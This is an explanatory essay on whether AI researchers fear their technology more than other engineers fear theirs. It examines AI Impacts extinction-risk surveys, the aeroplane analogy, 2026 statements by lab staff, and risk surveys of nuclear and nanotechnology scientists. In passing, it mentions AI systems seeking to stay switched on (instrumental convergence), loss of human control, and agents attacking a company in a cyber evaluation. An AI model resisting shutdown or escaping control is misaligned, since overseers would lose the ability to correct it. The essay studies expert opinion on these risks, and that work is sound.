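# Comparing AI researchers' views of risk with those of other engineers

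## The claim that AI researchers fear their technology more than other engineers do

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish on artificial intelligence (AI) how likely the technology is to end in catastrophe. In its recent surveys the median answer has been 5 or 10 percent for human extinction or something about as bad. Journalists, campaigners and some people in the field compare that figure with what an aircraft designer or a nuclear engineer would presumably say, usually without data on those engineers' views, and conclude that AI researchers fear their own technology more than any other technical profession does. No survey appears to have asked AI researchers and engineers in established fields the same question, so anyone who makes the comparison has to combine the AI figure with a different survey, an accident record or a guess.

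*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin published on 24 March 2023, opens with the best-known version of this claim: would a passenger still board a plane after learning that half the engineers who built it give it a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board? Harari is a historian. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that became known for criticising social media.

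The essay was the first prominent statement of the claim in print, though probably not its first use. Harris and Raskin made the same comparison in a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*, transcribed at The Singju Post. In a later conversation, also transcribed there, Harris recalled that the talk grew out of interviews with a hundred leading people in AI in January 2023, and that he and Raskin then took it to New York, Washington and San Francisco. Raskin also made the comparison on television that spring, in an interview with the news anchor Lester Holt, posted by a user of the Effective Altruism Forum as *Video Link*. Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" Raskin had just said, when asked for his own view of the survey figure, that he didn't know.

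### The survey behind the aeroplane

The 10 percent comes from the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts sent to people who had papers at two machine learning conferences in 2021. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Their median answer was 10 percent. It asked other respondents for the probability of the same outcome from future AI advances of any kind, and their median answer was 5 percent (Grace 2022).

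Harari and his co-authors described the respondents as over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies. Later in 2023, the journalist Mathias Sundin disputed this in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, pointing out that 738 people answered some part of the survey but only 162 answered the question about losing control. Of those 162, 81 gave 10 percent or more. "Half" was therefore accurate, but for a much smaller group, and publishing a paper at a conference does not mean that a researcher builds any leading company's systems.

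The essay also made an error that Sundin did not mention. It left out the loss of control and spoke of extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems", which is close to the wording of the second question. The median answer to that question was 5 percent, so fewer than half of that group can have answered 10 percent or more. Holt referred to an "extremely bad outcome" such as extinction, which comes from a third question, so within a few weeks the same aeroplane comparison was applied to three different survey questions.

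Sundin also overstated his case. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people whom AI Impacts had contacted and called the result a 4 percent response rate, although most of the missing people never saw that question. His objection to the plane comparison was better. Nobody knew how to build the superintelligent system that the worry is about, so there was no machine or design to assess. Asking AI researchers about it, he wrote, was like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the dangers of a jumbo jet. AI has advanced a long way since he wrote that, but the distinction still holds, because the survey respondents were judging a future machine while the engineers in the comparison are judging a plane that already exists.

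### September 2026

The comparison became prominent again in September 2026, this time based on statements by individuals rather than the survey. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes both statements.

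Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) then adapted the aeroplane analogy to Hubinger's view. In this version, Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. This meets part of Sundin's objection, since the dangerous plane is now a future one. It also weakens the original point, because the passenger is boarding a plane from the present generation. Hubinger himself made this distinction between present and future risk. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he rated the risk from today's models as low and gave the 10 percent figure as his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

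Coverage quickly lost details like these. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributed one man's estimate to Anthropic's "safety researchers" and changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", a much shorter period. Axios listed Hubinger's number beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction and the 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, a later newsletter by BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), left the engineers out of its headline question and took its odds from Hinton's range.

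### Climate change and green technology

A less famous comparison predates the essay and is in some ways better. In October 2022, Nathan Young, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, was defending the priority of AI risk in a question-and-answer thread, Lizka's *Ask (Everyone) Anything* (2022). He cited the AI Impacts survey and said its figures seemed much higher than those from a similar sample in any other field he could think of. He asked whether nearly half of the people who work in green technology would give climate change a 10 percent chance of killing a billion or more people, which was how he interpreted an "extremely bad outcome". He felt that green technology was the right comparison class, meaning the group against which to judge AI researchers' answers.

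Young's version usefully compares harms of roughly the same size. A plane crash kills a few hundred people, so an engineer's view of crashes is weak evidence of how engineers think about disasters on the scale of a civilisation. A week later another user, HowieL, made the AI side of the comparison more precise by pointing out that some respondents had answered explicit questions about extinction. The median answers were 5 and 10 percent, but nobody supplied a figure for green technologists.

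Green technologists are an odd comparison group, though, because they work on a remedy for climate change, while the AI researchers surveyed were judging harm from what their own field produces. Petroleum engineers would be a closer match for AI researchers, and green technologists are more like Hubinger, whose job is to prevent the harm he warns of. Still, the mismatch could make Young's test stronger. Concern about the climate presumably draws many people into green technology, which should raise that group's estimates. If ordinary machine learning researchers gave even higher numbers, worried people entering AI would be a poor explanation of the difference.

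### Three conclusions that people draw

Someone persuaded by the aeroplane may come away believing that AI is more dangerous than other technologies, that its researchers are more alarmed than other engineers, or that they accept more risk. A survey percentage bears on these very unequally. Part of the trouble is that "risk" covers several things a researcher might measure:

- A risk estimate is the probability a person gives for a defined harmful event. A hiker gives one when she puts the chance of lightning on the ridge this afternoon at 20 percent.
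- Risk perception is how large or worrying a person judges a hazard to be, usually on a rating scale. The same hiker rates lightning six out of seven, and might do so on a cloudless morning too.
- Risk attitude is a person's general willingness to accept risk. Her brother agrees about the 20 percent and sets off anyway, as he does with most things.
- A risk tolerance standard is a level of risk that an industry or regulator treats as acceptable. In the hikers' small world, it is their walking club's rule that no outing goes ahead if the chance of a storm exceeds 10 percent.

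The AI Impacts figures are risk estimates. Whether to board the plane is a matter of attitude and tolerance.

Researchers' estimates support the claim that AI is more dangerous only to the extent that they track the actual hazard, and critics have mostly questioned whether they do. The day after the Times essay, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called its opening wildly misleading, because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and on data while the AI numbers are "just made-up". The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) made a similar complaint about Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He argued that people who hear "10%" from a company's head of alignment science take it for an expert estimate, yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

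Both are right that the percentages are not backed by data as crash statistics are, so the true risk could be higher or lower. A passenger would not be reassured to learn that nobody could calculate the plane's chance of crashing. Evidence about the systems and their failures, together with some reason to trust the people who interpret it, would help settle the first claim.

The second claim, about how alarmed people are, can hold even if the numbers are invented, since a guess can frighten the person who makes it. Testing it requires putting the same question to comparable samples of both groups, and preferably measuring worry as well as probability, because the two can differ. A commenter on the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* disputed its remark that the concern AI researchers show in public seems "wildly out of step" with half of them giving 10 percent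 or more. The commenter doubted that the survey supported this inference and thought the post treated the probabilities as more considered judgements than they were. People can also express clear alarm without giving a percentage. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

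Giansiracusa also wrote that AI experts benefit when AI looks more powerful than it is and could easily deceive themselves about it, while airlines profit from getting people safely from A to B. If so, AI experts' stated concern may be too high. But by the same reasoning, aircraft makers have a motive to keep their engineers' doubts quiet, so commercial interest could inflate stated concern about AI and reduce stated concern about aircraft.

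Evidence for the claim that AI researchers accept more risk has to come from what people would go ahead with, or from the standards that bind them; their risk estimates are nearly irrelevant. The claim appears strong because an aircraft engineer who believed a plane had a 10 percent chance of crashing would be expected to ground it, while AI development continues. Coxon's phrase about gambling amounts to this accusation, but he also wrote that staff at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology first, despite the risk. Someone who reasons that way may have an ordinary dislike of risk and think that leaving would only make matters worse. CBS News also reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing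 frontier development, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profession is comfortable with the danger.

The Times essay made a simpler argument on this third point, which Giansiracusa said he loved despite his objections. Drug companies must pass rigorous safety checks before they sell a medicine, and the essay called for comparable caution with powerful AI. This argument is only about how much risk to tolerate, so it doesn't depend on any probability estimates from AI researchers.

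### What goes into a gap between two groups

Suppose a survey found that aircraft engineers gave a median probability of one in a million for a disaster in their field, compared with the AI researchers' 5 percent. (The aircraft figure is invented.) Part of the gap might reflect a real difference in how hazardous the two groups judge their technologies to be. The rest would come from differences in who was sampled, what they were asked, and what each group knows. These are explanations to consider before attributing the gap to fear. Their contributions can't simply be subtracted one after another, because nobody knows how large each one is and they overlap, since the choice of sample partly determines what the respondents know.

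Differences in who is surveyed can affect the comparison. AI Impacts invites people who have published research papers, while a survey of an engineering society might mostly reach people who maintain or certify equipment. Some people also ignore the invitation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the email she received, and speculated in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that those who do reply may be more junior or more eager to have their voices heard.

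The effect of the question is visible within the 2022 survey. One question asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI, and another asked only about cases caused by loss of control. The second outcome can't be more probable than the first, which includes it, yet its median was 10 percent against 5. Grace suggested that this might only be because different people answered the two questions and the middle of the distribution lies close to the divide between 5 and 10. Whatever the cause, the medians of two groups from the same field differed by a factor of two with no difference in the hazard. Such effects do seem to have limits. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question in the 2023 survey produced a median of 5 percent, and the other produced 10.

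The difference in knowledge is the hardest to deal with, because it does more than distort the comparison. Aircraft engineers can draw on accident records, and they are asked about machines that have already had to meet a safety standard. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains that when required reliability rises from 99.99 to 99.999 percent, engineers must allow for events that occur once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000. A design with a one-in-ten chance of crashing would not be approved, so a survey about airliners in service would not cover it. AI researchers are asked about systems that do not yet exist and have not met any standard. Inside an AI company, according to Axios, 10 percent can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty". An aircraft engineer asked about an untested design might well give a similar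 answer.

If engineers in another field gave 2 or 3 percent for an equally terrible outcome, the difference from AI researchers' 5 percent would be no larger than the difference between AI Impacts' two groups in 2022, and too small to support a conclusion. A gap of several thousandfold would be too large to attribute to phrasing, but it could still be due entirely to one group thinking of a single flight and the other of everything AI might ever do.

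## Which AI researchers are counted, and what they answer

In the newest round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, gives the mean as 18.3 percent. The researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, the same month as the argument over Coxon and Hubinger. AI Impacts asked the question in three versions. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of them, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The "half" in the aeroplane essay therefore now refers to about 760 people, up from 81.

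The median was 5 percent in 2023, so a headline saying that researchers' estimates doubled in a year would be accurate but rather misleading. As in 2022, the median is close to the divide between 5 and 10. With 51 percent of answers at 10 or above, about fifteen lower answers would have brought the combined median below 10. The mean is less sensitive to this, and it rose by about two points from the 16.2 percent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023.

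In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania looks at the spread of answers instead. He gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent for a December 2024 survey, evidently this one, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything." Respondents do disagree widely, since the upper quartile is twenty-five times the lower. But the lower quartile also means that about three quarters of them put the risk at 1 percent or more, and no airline could operate flights with a 1 percent chance of crashing.

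The same researchers look less alarmed when asked about their worries than their high risk estimates would suggest. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked how concerning various developments would be over the next thirty years, 83 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI making false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the share was 46 percent. They split almost evenly on the pace of development: 34 percent would be most optimistic about the next five years if progress were faster, 34 percent if it were slower, and 29 percent if it stayed at the current speed. Seventy-two percent wanted more research on AI safety.

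### How a survey gets its names

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers. A nuclear regulator can list the reactor operators it has licensed, but anyone may train a neural network. A survey team therefore has to decide who counts as an AI researcher and then find a source of their names.

AI Impacts selects researchers by publication. For the 2024 round, it looked for people who had published in 2023 at any of six venues: three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about one for every ten invitations. It had invited nearly a quarter of these respondents by mistake, and removing them left 1,580.

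Each of these choices affects whose views are counted. A doctoral student who was fourth author on a single ICLR paper in 2023 qualifies, but an engineer who spent that year training a flagship model at OpenAI and published nothing does not. AI Impacts' researchers think people at the frontier companies, which build the most capable systems, are probably under-represented because these companies publish less and less at the six venues.

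The list has also changed over the years, which complicates any trend:

| Year of answers | Where respondents had published | Respondents to the whole survey | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two machine learning conferences | 352 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 5% |
| 2022 | Two machine learning conferences | 738 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
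| 2024 | Six venues | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

Only the last two rounds share both a list of venues and a question. AI Impacts' 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, so it can't be right to describe its 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results.

The 2016 answers are still useful because they include the good outcomes. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The median was 5 percent for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, 25 percent for "on balance good", and 20 percent for "extremely good". The five medians add up to 80 percent rather than 100, which can happen when each is taken separately. Aircraft engineers have no equivalent of the "extremely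 good" outcome, since a plane that works very well just arrives on time.

Expected dates for high-level machine intelligence have moved much further than the risk estimates. In 2016, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the 2024 round, that date was 2042. Perhaps the risk estimates moved less because many respondents think the danger depends more on the technology itself than on when it arrives.

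### A small poll from October 2026

The December 2024 answers came before many developments, including the July 2026 cyber evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. More recently, the news publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints (papers posted before peer review).

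Of these researchers, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8 percent said it was not plausible at all. Yet 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, while 9.7 percent expected it to be extremely negative.

That last figure represents about ten people. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points in either direction, so the poll can't show whether opinion has shifted since 2024. Someone could also choose "very plausible" for a risk of 5 percent or 60 percent, so the answer can't be read as a probability.

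According to Playtech's headline, almost 40 percent want to slow the development of advanced systems, while Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping it. If both refer to the Cybernews poll, which seems likely, Sandle's figure is higher because it includes those who would stop development altogether, perhaps a dozen people.

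### Why other surveys look more cheerful

O'Donovan and colleagues drew their list of researchers from arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, more than in any round of the AI Impacts survey. Of the respondents, 87 percent said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two balance.

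This result is compatible with AI Impacts' 10 percent, so the difference doesn't mean that one of the surveys reached the wrong people. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases and also sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe might call the two balanced, and the 87 percent includes everyone who did. The 2016 respondents, who gave a median of 20 percent for an extremely good outcome, show how a person can hold both views. The samples may still differ somewhat, because an arXiv list should include some company researchers who post their work without submitting it to a conference, though how many is unclear.

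The 1,013 experts in a Pew Research Center survey were also optimistic. Portfolio reports that 56 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* notes that Pew defined an expert as someone living in the US whose work or research relates to AI and who was an author or presenter at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024. The article questions the impartiality of this group, joking that they are the sort of people who attend the chipmaker Nvidia's annual showcase and comparing them to a man selling a health tonic.

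The joke has a point, but the same reasoning would apply to AI Impacts, which also finds its respondents through conferences. Their answers produced the 10 percent figure that campaigners quote as a warning. That figure would be hard to explain if presenting work on AI made people incapable of worrying about it. Pew asked about AI's general effect on one country over twenty years, and a person can expect that to be good while thinking there is some chance of disaster.

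The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. It received 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Around 70 percent of respondents opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until there is a way to control such systems fully. A respondent could oppose a halt with almost any estimate of the danger. Some may think a halt would fail, or that researchers have to work out control on real systems.

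Experts can also look far more pessimistic when the question changes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Five of these, including environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, stayed above 10 percent in their judgment even with practical mitigations in place.

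That result is less pessimistic than it sounds beside AI Impacts' results, because "catastrophic" includes events far less severe than extinction. Examples are events that cause more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause financial losses that large. An expert could put the probability of such an event at 50 percent and the probability of extinction close to zero.

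### Safety specialists

To see how the choice of respondents affects the answers, we need to compare surveys that ask roughly the same question. One of the closer matches is a survey of people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research. In February 2026, 59 of them gave estimates that they agreed to make public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and their mean was 34 percent.

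Summit attendees chose to work on the problem, mostly because they think it is serious, so their higher number is unsurprising. But the two groups overlap a good deal. About a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents also gave 25 percent or more, so the typical summit attendee would fall near the edge of the most worried quarter of ordinary AI authors. Some of the gap may arise because the summit's figure seems to cover extinction from any cause, while AI Impacts asked only about AI. The fourteen months between the surveys could also matter.

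Interest in the subject can raise estimates of risk even among people without special expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers an audience at a Harvard event gave before anyone had spoken. The median was in the 40 to 60 percent range and the mean was 50.5 percent. The organisers had adapted AI Impacts' question, and they attributed the difference in results to self-selection, the change in wording, the answer format and the time that had passed. The audience gave higher estimates than the specialists at the summit, so a high estimate is not in itself a sign of knowledge.

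In the 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with the main ideas of safety research and their reactions to its arguments, to see how knowledge of the field relates to concern. They fell into two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

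The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, assuming that knowledge leads to concern. But concern could just as well lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI read about it, and people who find the risk implausible don't bother to learn the vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

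### Inside the laboratories

Coxon claimed in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of staff at the frontier companies, so there is no good way to check this. The claim is also imprecise, because "could" is consistent with almost any probability.

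The available evidence is mostly interviews. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, filmed 22 conversations with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had released 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high.

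Palisade says that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic. An engineer who works on making training runs cheaper and never thinks about extinction would have had little reason to agree to a filmed interview.

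The interviews help explain why someone who gives such odds would stay, which the percentages don't. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Irving rejects part of the usual defence, because he thinks the companies exaggerate how far they are trapped by one another and could stop unilaterally.

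Another set of interviews, from August and September 2025, allows a rough comparison between laboratories and universities. Of the 25 leading researchers interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth in capabilities. The two groups may see different things at work, or people who expect explosive growth may prefer to work where it would happen. Because the interviews covered only 25 people, chosen for their prominence, the difference is worth investigating but not well established.

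### Who built the plane?

The passenger in the aeroplane essay hears from the engineers who built the aircraft. The nearest equivalent is the technical staff of the frontier companies, who design, train and test the models. AI Impacts' sample includes some of them, but probably too few, and it mixes them with university researchers whose work may have nothing to do with any large model. Its respondents are closer to everyone who published on aeronautics in a given year, including people who build airliners, study turbulence or write software for drones.

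Safety staff at the AI companies are closer to an aircraft manufacturer's own safety engineers, so Axios' version of the analogy, which uses Boeing's head of safety, suits Hubinger. The summit attendees are more like people at a conference on air crashes. They may know more about crashes than anyone else, but nobody would take their views as typical of aerospace engineers.

It is hard to say whether a proper sample of laboratory staff would give a higher number than AI Impacts' 10 percent. It might, since laboratory researchers in the 2025 interviews took rapid progress more seriously than academics did, and several insiders have publicly named figures of 10 percent or more. But those who speak out are a self-selected group, and many of their colleagues hold shares in companies whose value depends on the technology being welcome. Concern is fairly widespread, as 1,300 employees signed the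 July 2026 letter on pacing, but their signatures don't show what probability they would give or what other employees think.

For now, the 10 percent figure is best attributed to authors at leading AI venues, as of December 2024. The natural comparison group would be authors at leading aeronautics or nuclear engineering venues, including those who have never worked in production.

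## What engineers and scientists in other fields say about their own technology

Like AI Impacts' respondents, authors at leading aeronautics venues publish research, but the two groups would differ in most other ways. Of the surveys of scientists in other fields covered here, the fullest concern nuclear waste and nanotechnology. Respondents rated risks or said whether they agreed that a risk exists, so their answers can't be compared directly with AI researchers' estimates of 5 or 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment.

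### Choosing whom to compare

Five features of a profession matter when its answers serve as the standard for AI researchers:

- The size of the worst harm, which for an airliner is a few hundred deaths.
- The maturity of the technology, since anyone judging an emerging one is partly forecasting.
- Closeness to the design. The people who invent a material may see it very differently from those who test whether it is toxic.
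- The financial or career stake. Someone whose grants, salary or shares depend on a technology being welcome has a reason to play down its dangers.
- Whether the failure in question has ever happened. Nuclear engineers have Chernobyl to reason from.

The table rates how closely seven groups match AI researchers on each feature. These ratings are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably put several of them one step higher or lower.

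| Group | Worst harm | Maturity | Closeness to design | Stake | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear engineers | Partial | Poor | Partial | Close | Poor |
| Aerospace engineers | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| Chemical engineers | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| Civil engineers | Partial | Poor | Close | Poor | Poor |
| Software engineers outside AI | Partial | Partial | Close | Partial | Poor |
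| Nanotechnologists | Partial | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| Synthetic biologists | Close | Close | Close | Close | Close |

Aerospace engineers, the group used in the best-known version of the comparison, are the poorest match for AI researchers. Their technology is old, its worst accident is tiny compared with human extinction, and they have learned much of what they know from crashes. Civil engineers are only a slightly better match, partly because people will keep needing bridges regardless of survey results. Software engineers often share an employer with AI researchers, which makes them an appealing comparison group, but they have watched software fail throughout their careers.

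Synthetic biologists, who redesign living things, are the best match for AI researchers. Their field is young, and an engineered pathogen could in principle kill enormous numbers of people, though none has. Nanotechnologists, who manipulate matter at the scale of molecules, are the next best match.

Someone who argues that AI should meet aviation's safety standards doesn't need the two fields to be closely matched, because the argument relies on aviation being the more mature industry. But to find out whether AI researchers are unusually alarmed, we need to compare them with people in a similar position who work on another technology.

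The evidence in this section comes from nuclear waste, nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, synthetic biology. It includes no separate figures for aerospace, chemical, civil or software engineers, so it can't show what aircraft engineers say about their own technology, which the aeroplane comparison takes for granted.

### Nuclear waste

For *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed people around 1990 in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities and a history of political conflict over waste. They drew their scientists and engineers from members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in six fields, ranging from physics and geology to medicine and engineering. Of those surveyed by post, 1,011 replied. The reported response rates were 67 percent in Colorado and 75 percent in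 New Mexico, whereas surveys of AI researchers tend to get about 8 to 10 percent.

The team put the same questions to 1,098 members of the public by telephone. It also surveyed state legislators, members of business associations and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. Everyone rated four stages of the nuclear process on a five-point scale from "extreme risk" to "no risk". This table gives the percentage of each group who chose one of the top two answers, "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk":

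| Stage | Scientists and engineers | Business members | Public | Sierra Club members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing nuclear energy | 26 | 29 | 52 | 69 |
| Storing waste temporarily | 31 | 36 | 59 | 67 |
| Transporting waste | 28 | 37 | 65 | 71 |
| Storing waste permanently | 25 | 35 | 56 | 69 |

At every stage, about half as many scientists as members of the public chose one of the top two answers. Scientific knowledge is probably not the whole reason for the scientists' lower ratings, because the business members gave fairly similar answers and most of them presumably had no training in radiation. The legislators' answers were also close to the scientists'. Even among the scientists, a quarter or more saw at least "a lot of risk" at each stage.

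These were scientists in general, and probably few of them had designed a reactor or a waste store. The results therefore show what technical people thought of a technology that most of them did not work on. Nuclear engineers might well have given lower ratings.

Jenkins-Smith and his team also adjusted for the fact that some people see danger everywhere, which surveys of AI researchers usually don't do. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how critical it was for government to reduce the risk from radioactive waste and from six other hazards (saccharin, nuclear energy, downhill skiing, genetic engineering, handguns and coal energy). They then subtracted each person's average for the six from that person's score for waste, so someone who rated everything a 9 would end up with zero.

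On this measure the public scored 3.25 and the scientists 2.55. The scientists were less worried than the public, but they still considered radioactive waste considerably more pressing than the average of the other hazards. An AI researcher's estimate of 10 percent would be easier to interpret if we also had that person's estimates for other risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and skiing.

The 1,011 scientists also disagreed among themselves. In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Barke and Jenkins-Smith compared scientists by discipline and employer in what appears to be the same sample. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their discipline, scientists in universities or in state and local government tended to see greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations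 or in private research laboratories.

AI shows signs of a similar split. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers at firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If this carries over to estimates of extinction, a survey made up mostly of university researchers would make the field look more worried than its researchers in industry are. But neither survey can show whether employers shape people's views or attract people who already hold them, and the laboratory staff who speak publicly about extinction tend to sound worried.

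### Nanotechnology

In earlier controversies over nuclear energy and food biotechnology, scientists mostly saw lower risks than the public did. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, describe this pattern in both the US and Europe, citing the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg among others. They then tested whether it held for nanotechnology, taking unusual care to make the two groups' views comparable.

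The survey of nanotechnology scientists used more than 90,000 publications to identify the roughly 1,000 US scientists whose work in the field had at least five citations. This threshold excluded people from unrelated disciplines who had happened to publish on the subject. The survey received 363 replies, a response rate of about 40 percent. These were compared with a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults, conducted the same summer with identical wording.

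The usual pattern held on most items, with more scientists expecting benefits such as better treatment of disease and a cleaner environment, and more of the public worrying about lost privacy, lost jobs, an arms race and use by terrorists. It reversed on health and pollution. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports that over 30 percent of scientists were concerned about risks to human health, compared with 20 percent of the public, and 20 percent of scientists were concerned about new pollution, compared with 15 percent of the public. The pollution gap is about as large as the scientist survey's margin of error, so the health result is more reliable.

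Scheufele summarized the scientists' message as "we don't know. The research hasn't been done," and said they weren't reporting known problems. Some people in AI mean something similar when they give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. This suggests that an expert's concern can reflect missing research as much as known problems.

The reversal did not appear everywhere. In Switzerland, *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) found the public more concerned than experts and industry, though Scheufele's team points out that its experts were a convenience sample of 46. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (Capon, Gillespie and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger Australian survey from 2013, covering 1,355 members of the public and 301 nanotechnology academics. Among those who gave an opinion, 66 percent of the public and 27 percent of the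 academics agreed that manufactured nanomaterials were a risk to their health. The public was also more worried about every product listed, from food to tennis racquets.

The academics' 27 percent is close to the American scientists' 30-odd percent, but the public's figure was 20 percent in the American survey and 66 percent in the Australian one. The two surveys asked different questions, and the Australian interviewers first told people that nanomaterials were already in over 1,000 products, including food containers and sunscreens. That could easily have raised the public's concern without affecting the specialists'. Scheufele and his colleagues offered a compatible explanation for the American result, which was that the debate over health and pollution had taken place among scientists, regulators and interest groups, with little news coverage.

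Whether experts seem more alarmed than the public can depend mainly on what the public has heard. Experts in a field could look unusually worried one year and unusually relaxed a few years later without any of them changing their minds. This weakens any claim that AI researchers are more frightened than ordinary people, because public awareness of AI has been changing fast.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain why Australian academics saw less risk in nanotechnology than the public did. Members of the public who had discussed the technology or looked it up were less worried than those who had never heard of it, but they still saw clearly more risk than the academics. The academics may have known more than even these people. They also had careers in the field and more trust in institutions such as the health department.

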